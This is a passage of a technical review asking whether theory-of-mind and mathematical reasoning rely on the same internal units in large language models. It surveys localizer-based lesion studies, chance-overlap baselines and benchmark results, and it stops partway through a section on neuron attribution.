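# Do Theory of Mind and Mathematical Reasoning Share Internal Substrates in Large Language Models?

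## What the question asks about false beliefs, mathematics and model units

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. The larger ones can work out where a character in a story will look for a lost object. This calls on theory of mind (ToM), the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others, including beliefs that differ from the facts. They can also solve equations, which calls on mathematical reasoning. Researchers have not settled whether the same internal parts of a model matter for both abilities.

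Neuroscientists have long studied whether people use the same brain regions for theory of mind and mathematical reasoning, and most hold that they use different ones. Researchers who study LLMs have borrowed the neuroscientists' method for finding those regions. Unlike anyone studying a healthy brain, they can also set chosen parts of a model to zero while it runs, which they call a lesion, and measure what the model can no longer do.

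### False beliefs, photographs and sums

Psychologists test ToM with false-belief tasks, which ask what a character will think or do when the character's belief is out of date. The meta-analysis *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* reprints one from Aichhorn and colleagues. Julia sees an ice-cream van set off for the lake but does not see it change course for the town hall. Where will she look for it? The right answer is the lake, but someone who keeps track only of where the van is will answer "the town hall".

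A matching story uses a photograph instead of a belief. Julia photographs the van in front of a pond, and the van moves to the market place before the picture comes back from the developer. The reader is then asked where the van is in the picture. As before, the right answer is the old location, and the reader has to keep an outdated version of the scene separate from the current one. Only the belief story requires the reader to attribute the outdated version to somebody's mind.

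Some pairs match less closely. *The neural basis of theory of mind* gives an example from the standard set in which Barbara leaves her shoes under her dress and her sister moves them, while in the control story erosion makes old maps of some islands wrong. Both stories involve false content, but the belief story also has two people, a family tie and a school dance. A part of a model that responds to people but not to beliefs would therefore respond differently to the two stories.

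"Mathematics" also covers several kinds of task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) distinguishes arithmetic, such as (2+3)×4, from algebra, such as (a+b)×c, and both from mathematical problem solving, which includes word problems. A word problem about a woman whose ducks lay sixteen eggs a day requires calculation, but the reader must also keep track of who has what. It therefore resembles a false-belief story far more than a bare sum does. If a model used the same parts for Julia's van and for the ducks, the reason could be that both are stories about objects changing place or owner, and we would learn little about arithmetic from the overlap.

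### Blocks and units

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current LLMs, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward layer transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received. After the last block, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

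A unit is one number in the vector that a block of the model outputs. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, has 32 blocks, each of which outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers (Meta's Llama Team, 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*). *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) multiplies these two figures to get 131,072 units for a model of this shape.

These units are not independent. Each block adds to what it receives, so coordinate 700 after block 20 equals coordinate 700 after block 19 plus whatever block 20 contributed. Units also differ from what other researchers call neurons, which are the values inside the feed-forward layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of these per block. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons, so its results need not carry over to units.

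### How a localizer works

A localizer is a pair of stimulus sets, one that demands an ability and one that does not. Neuroscientists use localizers because the position of a functional region differs from person to person, so a fixed map of the brain would miss it. In *Left-Hemisphere Cortical Language Regions Respond Equally to Observed Dialogue and Monologue*, participants in a scanner read false-belief and false-photograph stories for ten seconds each, then had four seconds to answer a true/false question. The analyst compares how each small cube of brain tissue responds to the two kinds of story. Responses to whatever both kinds require (reading, remembering places, pressing a button) should cancel out, and the cubes with a reliable difference make up that person's ToM regions.

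The procedure for a model is nearly the same. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, run ten stories of each kind through the model, average each unit's activation over the tokens of a story, and compute Welch's t for every unit:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_P - \bar{a}_N}{\sqrt{s_P^2/n_P + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_P$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the unit's mean activations on the demanding set and the control set, $s_P^2$ and $s_N^2$ are the variances, and $n_P$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of stimuli. The 1% of units with the highest t values are the "ToM units". This ranking always selects 1% of units, so even if units responded more strongly to belief stories only by chance, it would still yield 1,311 units in Llama-3.1-8B, with t values above roughly 2.5.

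The control set matters as much as the demanding one. For mathematics, Jamaa and colleagues contrast additions and subtractions of numbers between 100 and 200 with the same operations on numbers between 1 and 20, which cancels out anything the model uses equally for hard and easy problems. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) instead contrasts mathematics questions with false-belief and false-photograph questions. This contrast works for finding units that respond more to mathematics than to stories, but it would be a poor test of whether mathematics and ToM share units. A unit that responds equally to both can't score well on it, so low overlap would come partly from the design.

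### The human evidence

Researchers who use localizers in people mostly find three distinct networks. False-belief stories, compared with false-photograph stories, raise activity in the temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain, the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex, as *Taking common ground into account* reports. The multiple demand (MD) network, a set of frontal and parietal regions, responds more as many kinds of task, including arithmetic, get harder. A third network, in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds to language, and Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) argue in *The language network as a natural kind* that it does so selectively. Studies of brain damage also support this separation. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite patients with injuries confined to the language areas who had severe trouble with language but could still calculate and reason about other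 minds. The border between ToM and MD regions matters most here, and the best evidence on it comes from mapping individual brains. In *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals*, a frontoparietal network responded to rising working-memory load while the neighbouring networks for language, ToM and episodic thought did not. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* reports that in individual brains the prefrontal regions for ToM often lie right beside those for cognitive control without overlapping them, and that averaging over a group hides the border.

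Some researchers doubt that these networks are so cleanly separated. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, cite Murphy and Woolnough, who think the case for a language network relies too heavily on imaging, and Forkel and Hagoort, who question whether the form of language can be separated from its use at all. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network* discusses an earlier meta-analysis in which ToM tasks and tasks about word meaning activated some of the same areas. The cause is unclear. ToM tasks may require processing of meaning, or the sentences in the studies of meaning may have been about people. Kisako and colleagues cite Nakai and Okanoya, who found syntactic priming between arithmetic expressions and sentences. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across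 tasks* offers a caution for anyone designing a localizer. When 52 people read sentences and lists of nonwords, the MD network responded to both once the participants had a task to do. Most of these objections concern the boundaries of the language network. They are much weaker as objections to the separation between ToM and MD regions, which is the human counterpart of the question about models.

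### Three senses of a shared substrate

The claim that ToM and mathematics share a substrate in an LLM could mean that the two localizers select the same units, that both abilities depend on the same units, or that the model performs the same computation for both. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

The localizer selects units only by how they respond. A unit can respond more to belief stories even if nothing later in the model depends on it. The localizer can also miss a unit that the model needs. Suppose a unit helps track the ice-cream van's location. It would be about equally active in the belief story and the photograph story, so its t would be near zero and the localizer would not select it, even though the model could not answer either question without it.

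To test whether a model needs certain units for a task, researchers have to intervene on those units. If lesioning a set of units lowers accuracy on both false-belief tasks and mathematics, and lesioning a random set of the same size does not, then the model probably needs the first set for both. This evidence isn't conclusive because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, activations in a working model are seldom exactly zero. Zeroing them can push the model into a state unlike any it normally reaches, and some of the lost accuracy may come from that. Hanna and colleagues also note that such a lesion can show that units are necessary but not that they are sufficient, which is one reason some researchers prefer to look for circuits, small subgraphs of a model that suffice for a task.

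Two tasks share a computation if the model performs the same operation for both, whether or not it uses the same units. For example, an operation that retrieves the value last attached to a name could serve for both "Julia thinks the van is at the lake" and "x is 7". A model might use one set of units for this operation in both cases, or it might have learned the operation twice, in two places. If it learned the operation twice, the localizers would select different units for each task and lesions would affect the tasks separately, even though the computation was the same. Conversely, one set of units can take part in different operations depending on the input.

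### Four measurements and what each view predicts

In this report, an organisation is *modular* if each ability depends on its own small set of units and still works without the other's. It is *shared* if both abilities depend on the same small set. It is *distributed* if each ability depends slightly on a great many units, so that no small set matters much more than any other. These definitions cover only which units each ability needs, and leave open whether the two abilities use the same computations.

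The natural experiment is to lesion the units that the ToM localizer selects, score the model on ToM and mathematics tests, and then repeat this with the units that the mathematics localizer selects. A lesion is called cross-task when the model is scored on tests of the other ability. For each of the four combinations of lesion and test, the table gives the expected loss of accuracy beyond what a random lesion of equal size causes.

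| View | ToM lesion, ToM tests | ToM lesion, mathematics tests | Mathematics lesion, ToM tests | Mathematics lesion, mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | large | little or none | little or none | large |
| Shared | large | large | large | large |
| Distributed | little or none | little or none | little or none | little or none |
| One-way dependence | large | little or none | large | large |

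The modular row is a double dissociation, in which each lesion harms its own domain more than the other. Han and colleagues make the same prediction for their own experiments, that disabling the neurons behind one task should impair other tasks in the same domain and leave tasks in different domains alone. How much a double dissociation proves is disputed. The last row covers the case in which ToM relies on some general resource that the mathematics localizer picks up, as well as on units of its own. This case differs from the shared view in only one cell, the effect of the ToM lesion on mathematics. Jamaa and colleagues scored the mathematics lesion on ToM tests but did not run the reverse, so their results cannot distinguish this case from the shared view.

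The distributed row has a different weakness. A localizer that simply picked the wrong units would produce the same flat pattern.

Comparing losses between tests also takes care because guessing gives different scores. The ToM tests that Jamaa and colleagues use offer two answers, so guessing gets about 50%, whereas their text-only mathematics test offers four, so guessing gets 25%. A model that starts at 80% on both can lose 30 points on ToM before it does no better than guessing, and 55 on mathematics. It is safer to compare the effects of two lesions on the same test than the effects of one lesion on two tests.

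### How much overlap to expect by chance

Whether two localizers select the same units is a simpler matter, since one can count. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The IoU runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Two random sets will share a few units by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppose sets A and B each contain a random 1% of the 131,072 units, or about 1,311. Each unit in A has a 1% chance of also being in B, so the sets share about 13 units on average. Their union then has 1,311 + 1,311 − 13 = 2,609 units, and the IoU is 13/2,609, or about 0.5%. More generally, if each set contains a fraction *p* of all units, the expected IoU is close to *p*/(2 − *p*).

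By chance, two sets would share about 13 units, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. Two sets that share 26 units therefore overlap well beyond chance, but they still consist mostly of different units. Their IoU is only 1%, and 98% of each set is absent from the other.

Han and colleagues selected the most important neurons for each of 46 tasks at several cut-offs and averaged the overlap over six models. The table below gives their results, with a chance column calculated from the formula above.

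| Share of neurons selected | IoU by chance | IoU, tasks in different domains | IoU, tasks in the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 2.4% | 12.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% |

At the 0.1% cut-off, tasks from different domains overlap by 3%, far less than tasks from the same domain. Han and colleagues emphasise this gap, which is real, but the 3% overlap is still about sixty times what random sets would produce. These figures are only indirect evidence on ToM and arithmetic, because the cross-domain column pools every pairing of language, formal, physical and social tasks, and none of the nine social tasks is a false-belief story like the one about Julia.

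Uniform chance is a weak baseline because it treats every unit as equally likely to be selected. Han and colleagues find that the neurons for all four domains concentrate in the same middle-to-late layers. If two localizers in Llama-3.1-8B each drew their 1,311 units at random from the same 16 blocks, the expected overlap would double from 13 to about 26 units, an IoU of 1%, even if the abilities were unrelated. The carry-over from block to block can also make the overlap more variable. If units were drawn from all blocks but in runs of ten, with the same coordinate selected in ten successive blocks, the average overlap would stay at 13 but its standard deviation would rise from 3.6 to about 11, so 26 shared units would no longer be surprising. A better baseline would draw random sets that preserve each localizer's number of units per block and keep such runs together.

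## The direct experiments that disable false-belief and arithmetic units

Two studies directly test how disabling false-belief or arithmetic units affects ToM and mathematics. AlKhamissi and colleagues mainly wanted to find language units, but they also tried their method on ToM and mathematics, with mixed results. Jamaa and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, then ran a larger experiment on ToM and mathematics alone. Their results made them doubt that the localizers find the right units.

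### Lesions to language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues first compared how units in ten models responded to 240 twelve-word sentences and to 240 strings of twelve made-up words. They then zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t-values in this comparison and scored each model on three benchmarks (standard test sets) of grammar and language understanding. The average score fell from 73.3% to 44.8%, whereas zeroing the same number of random units lowered it only to 70.9%. Zeroing the language units did more harm than zeroing random ones in every model, by at least 10 points. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B still had the fox jump over the lazy dog after random units were zeroed, but produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after the language units were zeroed.

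So a localizer designed for brain scanners can pick out units that a model needs. The result also shows how a lesion could lower a ToM or mathematics score by damaging language. As AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, a model without its language units cannot understand a question in words, so it would fail both the question about Julia's ice-cream van and algebra problems. Anyone who claims that a lesion specifically impairs ToM therefore has to check that the model can still handle language.

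### The false-belief and arithmetic localizers

AlKhamissi and colleagues studied ToM and mathematics in ten instruction-tuned models with roughly 3 to 13 billion parameters. Two of these had also been in the language experiment, so the study covered 18 models in total. The ToM localizer consists of ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories from a standard set for brain scanning. In one belief story, the Garcia family leaves a game at 3-3 because they expect rain to stop it, and the game ends 5-3 while they are on the subway. The models are asked whether the family arrives home believing that the score is 5-3. In one control story, books from the early 1900s describe a country's prosperity, and then a plague ruins its economy. The models received the same instructions as people in the scanner, including which button to press.

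The arithmetic localizer contrasts 100 hard addition and subtraction problems, which use three-digit numbers, with 100 easy ones. The researchers call the units it selects MD units, after the brain network, but "arithmetic units" is more accurate because all the problems are arithmetic. Each prompt included the answer, such as "Solve 151 + 192?" followed by 343, so the model didn't need to compute it. The model may have done some of the addition anyway, because it predicts each token before reading it. But the localizer averages activations over every token in the prompt, and those from just before the answer are only a small part of that average. A unit that merely responds to three-digit numbers could therefore rank as high as one that helps add them.

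The ranking also depends heavily on the number of stimuli. Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 0.62 over ten belief stories and 0.50 over ten photograph stories, with variances of 0.0100 and 0.0196. Its Welch's t is

$$t = \frac{0.62 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.0100/10 + 0.0196/10}} = \frac{0.12}{0.0544} \approx 2.2$$

This is below about 2.5, the value that 1% of units would exceed by chance. With the same means and variances but 100 stimuli of each kind, as in the arithmetic localizer, t would be 7.0. The list of ToM units therefore probably contains many more chance selections than the list of arithmetic units. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that ToM units were scattered across the layers, while arithmetic and language units clustered. They suspect that the ToM units were scattered because the number of stories was small.

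A unit can also have a high t when the difference between its means is small, if its variances are small too. A unit with means of 0.52 and 0.50 and variances of 0.0001 has a t of 4.5, so it outranks the unit in the calculation above, whose difference is six times as large. A lesion removes a unit's whole activation, including the part that is the same for both kinds of story. Zeroing the unit with a mean of 0.62 removes all 0.62, of which only 0.12 is specific to belief stories.

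### Arithmetic lesions and the MATH benchmark

To test the arithmetic units, AlKhamissi and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of MATH, a benchmark of 4,914 questions on algebra, geometry, probability and other topics. Each question has four options, and they counted the one the model gave the highest probability as its answer. For comparison, they lesioned three random sets of units in each model and averaged the scores. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the benchmark's five levels of difficulty. The last column is the score after the arithmetic lesion minus the average score after the random lesions, calculated from unrounded scores.

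| Model | Intact | Arithmetic lesion | Random lesion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 | −9.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.4 | 25.5 | 28.7 | −3.2 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 35.5 | −2.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 35.7 | 36.0 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 | +0.5 |
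| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 | +0.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8 | 25.8 | 25.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.0 | 28.5 | 26.9 | +1.5 |
| Mean | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 | −1.4 |

Only Phi-3.5-Mini shows a clear effect. Without it, the mean difference is about half a point. Several of the other models could not have shown much of an effect, because they already scored near the 25% expected from guessing. Before lesioning, Falcon-7B scored at chance, and the two Llama-2 models scored only a few points higher.

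AlKhamissi and colleagues also expected the lesion to lower accuracy more on harder questions, because the human MD network responds more to harder problems. They name Phi, Gemma and Llama-2-13B as models that show this, but their scores by level do not really support it. Phi lost 14 points on the easiest questions and fewer than 5 on the hardest, where it started at 32% and so had less to lose. Gemma lost 4.4, 2.6, 5.5, 3.0 and 3.3 points from the easiest level to the hardest, with no clear trend. Llama-2-13B gained about 3 points at the easiest level and lost between 4 and 7 at each of the others, which is in the expected direction, but all of these scores are close to guessing.

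### False-belief lesions and the ToMi benchmark

The researchers tested ToM with ToMi, a set of short stories that a program generates from rules. In each story, two characters are in a room with an object that moves from one container to another. In 231 questions, the character being asked about was away when the object moved and so has a false belief. In the other 389, that character was present and has a true belief. Each question offers two answers. The table gives accuracy on the false-belief questions, then the mean of the false-belief and true-belief scores.

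| Model | False belief, intact | False belief, ToM lesion | False belief, random lesion | Mean of both, intact | Mean of both, ToM lesion | Mean of both, random lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 78.1 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 | 66.0 | 59.6 | 59.0 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 | 64.4 | 68.2 |
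| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 72.5 | 63.0 | 69.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 48.1 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 68.5 | 58.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 53.5 |
| Mean | 61.7 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

On the false-belief questions, the ToM lesion lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 points more than a random lesion did in seven of the ten models. This is some evidence that the localizer finds something, but accuracy on these questions depends on response bias as well as ability. A model that always names the object's current location gets every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong. Llama-3.2-3B comes close to this without any lesion, scoring 93% on true beliefs and 10% on false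 ones. Lesions can also create this bias. Under the ToM lesion, Phi's score on false beliefs fell from 51% to 18% while its score on true beliefs rose from 86% to 98%, and random lesions had almost exactly the same effect.

The mean of the two scores is a fairer measure because any fixed habit gets 50%. It would still detect a real loss of ToM, because a model that could no longer track beliefs might well fall back on the object's current location, and its mean would then drop to 50%. Over the ten models, this measure is 60.0% after the ToM lesion and 60.1% after the random lesion. The gap in Llama-2-13B disappears. Mistral-7B (6 points), Gemma (4) and Llama-3.1-8B (3) still score lower after the ToM lesion than after a random one, while Qwen2.5-3B scores 13 points higher. The Qwen figure is based on only three random draws, and could be explained by a draw that happened to include outlier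 units, whose activations are many times larger than those of their neighbours.

When AlKhamissi and colleagues doubled the ToM lesion to 2% of units, Mistral-7B's score on false beliefs fell from 79% to 40%, while its score on true beliefs rose from 66% to 72%. Random lesions of the same size left it at about 67% on both. If any of the ten models has ToM units of the kind the localizer is supposed to find, it is probably Mistral-7B. In both Qwen models, however, the larger random lesions again did much more harm than the ToM lesion.

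AlKhamissi and colleagues count three models as having specialised arithmetic units and four as having specialised ToM units, and they report a significant effect within each group. They seem to have formed these groups by looking at the results, in which case the p-values mean little. A paired t-test over all ten models, calculated from the tables above, gives t = −1.4 for MATH and −0.7 for the false-belief questions. Neither reaches the threshold of about ±2.3 for significance at the 5% level. The researchers conclude that ToM and arithmetic units seem to exist in some models and not others, but "in one or two models" would fit the numbers better.

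None of these tests measures how disabling the units for one ability affects the other. AlKhamissi and colleagues scored the ToM lesion only on ToMi and the arithmetic lesion only on MATH, so even a clear result could not have shown whether the abilities share units.

### A larger experiment with more controls

Jamaa and colleagues used the same two localizers on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The language models are three from the Llama family, five Qwen2.5 models, two from Mistral, and Phi-3.5-Mini. The vision-language models are two Llamas and three Qwens, the largest with 90 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision is on both lists. All the models are tuned to follow instructions. Eight of the 11 language models are from the Llama and Qwen families, so the 11 results are not fully independent.

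Four of the models in the new experiment had also been in the earlier study. It leaves out most of those in which the earlier lesions had worked, including Mistral-7B, Gemma-1.1-7B and Llama-2-13B. Of the four, only Llama-3.1-8B had shown an effect of the ToM lesion, and only Phi had shown a clear effect of the arithmetic lesion. The new experiment therefore tests whether the method works in general, and a negative result would not contradict the earlier result for Mistral-7B.

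In each model, the researchers zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t (the "top units") and compared the result with two controls. The first was a random 1% of units, drawn uniformly from all the blocks. They repeated this draw 15 times, which gives a much steadier baseline than the earlier study's three draws. The second was the 1% with the lowest t (the "bottom units"). Jamaa and colleagues describe these as the least active units, but by their formula the lowest values of t are large negative ones. A bottom unit in the arithmetic localizer therefore responds reliably more to easy sums than to hard ones, and it may be very active in both.

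They also added tests:

| Test | What the model has to answer | Questions | Models scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where a character thinks an object is, after a short generated story | 231 | 11 language |
| OpenToM | The same kind of question after a longer story with personalities and motives | 686 | 11 language |
| FanToM | What a character believes after missing part of a conversation | 642 | 11 language |
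| MATH | Text questions on algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4,914 | 11 language |
| MathVista | Mathematical questions about images | 540 | 5 vision-language |
| MMStar | Questions about images, on perception, logic, science and mathematics | 1,500 | 5 vision-language |

GPT-3.5-Turbo drafted OpenToM's stories and people corrected them, while FanToM is based on 256 conversations that characters enter and leave. All the ToM questions are about what one character believes about the world. The researchers left out questions about what one character thinks another believes because models do much worse on them, so disabling units could have lowered accuracy only slightly. MMStar may be a poor test of arithmetic units because much of it is about what is visible in a picture.

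Jamaa and colleagues labelled the answer options with letters and had the model generate one letter, so they could score a one-word answer in ToMi and a formula in MATH the same way. But matching the answer to its letter is an extra step that can fail. A lesioned model might compute the right answer, that Julia will go to the lake, and still produce the wrong letter or no letter at all. The random lesions control for this only if they disturb the choice of letters as much as the top lesions do.

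The researchers scored only false-belief questions on ToMi and OpenToM. Phi's results in the earlier study show why this is a problem. Without true-belief questions, a lesion that only makes a model more likely to name the object's current location can't be distinguished from one that impairs ToM.

### What the larger experiment found

Jamaa and colleagues used paired t-tests across models to compare the effects of disabling top, random and bottom units. Disabling the top units did not cause a significantly larger performance loss than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. This was true for ToM units on the ToM tests and for arithmetic units on the mathematical tests.

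The strength of this evidence depends on how small an effect the tests could have detected. With 11 models, the mean difference must be at least 0.67 times its standard deviation across models to be significant at the 5% level. With the 5 vision-language models, it must be at least 1.24 times the standard deviation. In the earlier study, the difference between ToM and random lesions on false-belief questions had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. If the models in the larger experiment varied as much, the ToM lesion would have had to lower scores by about 8 points more than a random one to be significant. Using 15 random draws probably reduced this variation, but the tests could still have missed an average effect of a few points. They are very unlikely to have missed an effect as large as that of the language lesion, which lowered scores by 26 points more than a random one.

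The bottom lesions also lowered accuracy, and on MATH they did so significantly more than either the top or the random lesions. Jamaa and colleagues had expected the bottom units to matter least, and they take this as a reason to doubt the localizer. It is less surprising given that a unit with a large negative t still responds differently to hard and easy sums, and so may carry information that the model uses. At the very least, a high t is a poor guide to which units a model needs for MATH.

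The cross-task lesion bears most directly on shared substrates. Jamaa and colleagues zeroed the top arithmetic units in the 11 language models and tested them on ToM. On ToMi, OpenToM and FanToM, the average performance drop was larger than when they zeroed the ToM units. (In their abstract, they say only that this "often" happened.) They plot the drops for each model but don't report accuracies, so the direction of the difference is clear but its size is not.

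This result would favour a shared substrate, or at least a one-way dependence of ToM on the arithmetic units, if the arithmetic lesion harmed ToM more than a random lesion did, since the modular view predicts little or no harm. Jamaa and colleagues compared the arithmetic lesion with the ToM lesion but did not report how it compares with a random lesion on the same tests. Since the ToM lesion did no significantly greater harm than a random one, another lesion can easily do more harm than the ToM lesion without doing more than a random lesion would. In an extreme example from the earlier study, Qwen2.5-3B scored 77% on false beliefs after the ToM lesion and 47% after random lesions, so almost any set of units in that model would have looked more important for ToM than the "ToM units".

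Even if the arithmetic lesion turns out to be worse than a random one, the location of the units could explain the difference. In the earlier study, arithmetic units clustered in particular layers while ToM units were scattered. Zeroing many units in a few successive layers may disrupt a model's handling of text more than zeroing the same number across many layers. In that case, the arithmetic lesion would harm the model's performance in general, including on ToM.

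Jamaa and colleagues conclude that their localizers failed to separate units for ToM from units for mathematics, and that the localizers may be at fault. They don't claim to have shown that the two abilities share units. Their caution seems right, since badly chosen units would produce the same flat result as a distributed organisation.

### Measurements that are still missing

The table shows which combinations of lesion and test the two studies report.

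| Lesion | ToM tests | Mathematics tests | General language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToM units | yes | no | no |
| Arithmetic units | yes, but compared only with the ToM lesion | yes | no |
| Language units | no | no | yes |

Jamaa and colleagues did not test mathematics performance after disabling the ToM units. That test matters most because it would distinguish a shared substrate from one-way dependence. They already had the ToM units, the models and the MATH questions, so it would have been a small addition to their experiment.

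A general language test would have been almost as useful. AlKhamissi and colleagues had three such benchmarks but ran them only after disabling the language units. If either team had run them after disabling the arithmetic units, we would know whether a model that fails false-belief tests can still tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one.

Neither paper reports how many units the two localizers have in common. Both teams could have counted them without another experiment, because they had already ranked every unit in every model with both localizers. If the two lists for Llama-3.1-8B shared 500 units instead of the roughly 13 expected by chance, the cross-task result would not be surprising, because the two lesions would disable many of the same units.

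The arithmetic localizer contains only addition and subtraction, while MATH contains algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A question about the roots of a polynomial may require some addition, but a model can easily fail it for other reasons, and the addition is often no harder than the localizer's easy sums. Neither team tested the arithmetic lesion on plain sums. The lesion may destroy a model's ability to add three-digit numbers, with MATH not sensitive enough to show it. Or it may have no effect on addition, in which case the name "arithmetic units" is wrong and the cross-task result is not evidence about arithmetic. Testing the lesioned models on a few hundred sums like those in the localizer would settle which explanation is right.

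Among other improvements, Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication and division to the arithmetic localizer, along with logic puzzles and memory tasks, which engage the MD network in people. The non-arithmetic tasks would help identify a general resource for hard problems. But they would make the localizer less useful for testing whether ToM shares units with arithmetic, because an overlap might come from the memory tasks.

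For ToM, they propose adding a second contrast, taken from brain research, that compares 48 stories about physical or emotional pain with versions of the same stories without the pain. They would keep only the units that both contrasts select. This would filter out much of the noise from having only ten stories of each kind. If chance alone decided the rankings, only about 13 units in Llama-3.1-8B would pass both contrasts, instead of the 1,311 that pass one. But a story about pain need not involve a false belief, so the units that pass both might respond to people and their feelings, a broader category than the ToM benchmarks test.

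They also suggest looking at the values that the attention and feed-forward layers compute inside each block, before the block adds them to its output. This may matter more than the choice of stories, because zeroing a coordinate of a block's output erases what earlier blocks added to it as well as what the block itself added. A lesion inside a block would be easier to attribute to a particular step in the computation.

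As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the cross-task comparison or completed its missing half. The closest later work, by Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), uses a much larger set of ToM stimuli but compares ToM with pragmatic reasoning about language, not arithmetic.

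## The case that the two abilities have separate substrates

Researchers who expect ToM and mathematics to have separate substrates in LLMs usually start from evidence that the two are separate in the human brain. They argue that training on text should favour a similar division, and they cite experiments in which disabling parts of a model removed one ability and mostly spared others.

### Language, thought and two routes to modularity

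Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language in the world. A speaker uses formal competence to choose "are" after "the dogs in my bedroom", although the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence draws on four abilities they discuss that aren't specific to language: formal reasoning, world knowledge, situation modelling (following what is going on in a story or conversation) and social reasoning. Mathematics belongs to formal reasoning and ToM to social reasoning, so the paper treats them as different abilities from the outset.

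The distinction rests on evidence of separate networks in the human brain, especially evidence from people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language but can still calculate and cope with complex social situations. Mahowald and colleagues report that the models they assessed had close to human-level grammar, but that the models' functional abilities were patchy and improved less consistently with scale. They suggest that a model might need separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence to use language as people do.

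Hanna and colleagues summarise two ways a model could get such mechanisms. Designers can build the modules in (architectural modularity), or the modules can form during training without being designed (emergent modularity). Transformers seem suited to emergent modularity, because some of their attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) come to specialise, if imperfectly, in particular grammatical relations or in repeating earlier patterns.

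This argument mostly concerns the separation of language from other abilities. A model with one module for language and another for all reasoning would fit the aphasia evidence, and ToM and mathematics would then share a substrate. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) also disputes the inference from aphasia, arguing that even if adults use different mechanisms for language and thought, the two need not have developed separately. That objection somewhat weakens the case that modules will emerge in training. It is less relevant to claims about which parts a finished model needs, which require evidence from models anyway.

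### Neurons in models that nobody divided

The best evidence that reasoning abilities separate without being told to comes from Han and colleagues, whose overlap figures for 46 tasks appeared earlier. Their six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and no built-in modules for kinds of reasoning. They select neurons with attribution patching, which unlike a localizer takes account of whether the model's answer depends on a neuron. Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score is

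$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each version, and $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ measures how fast the model's preference for the right answer over the alternative changes with that activation. If a neuron's activation is 0.8 on the original and 0.3 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.4, its score is 0.2. A neuron that reacts strongly to the changed digit but doesn't affect the answer scores zero.

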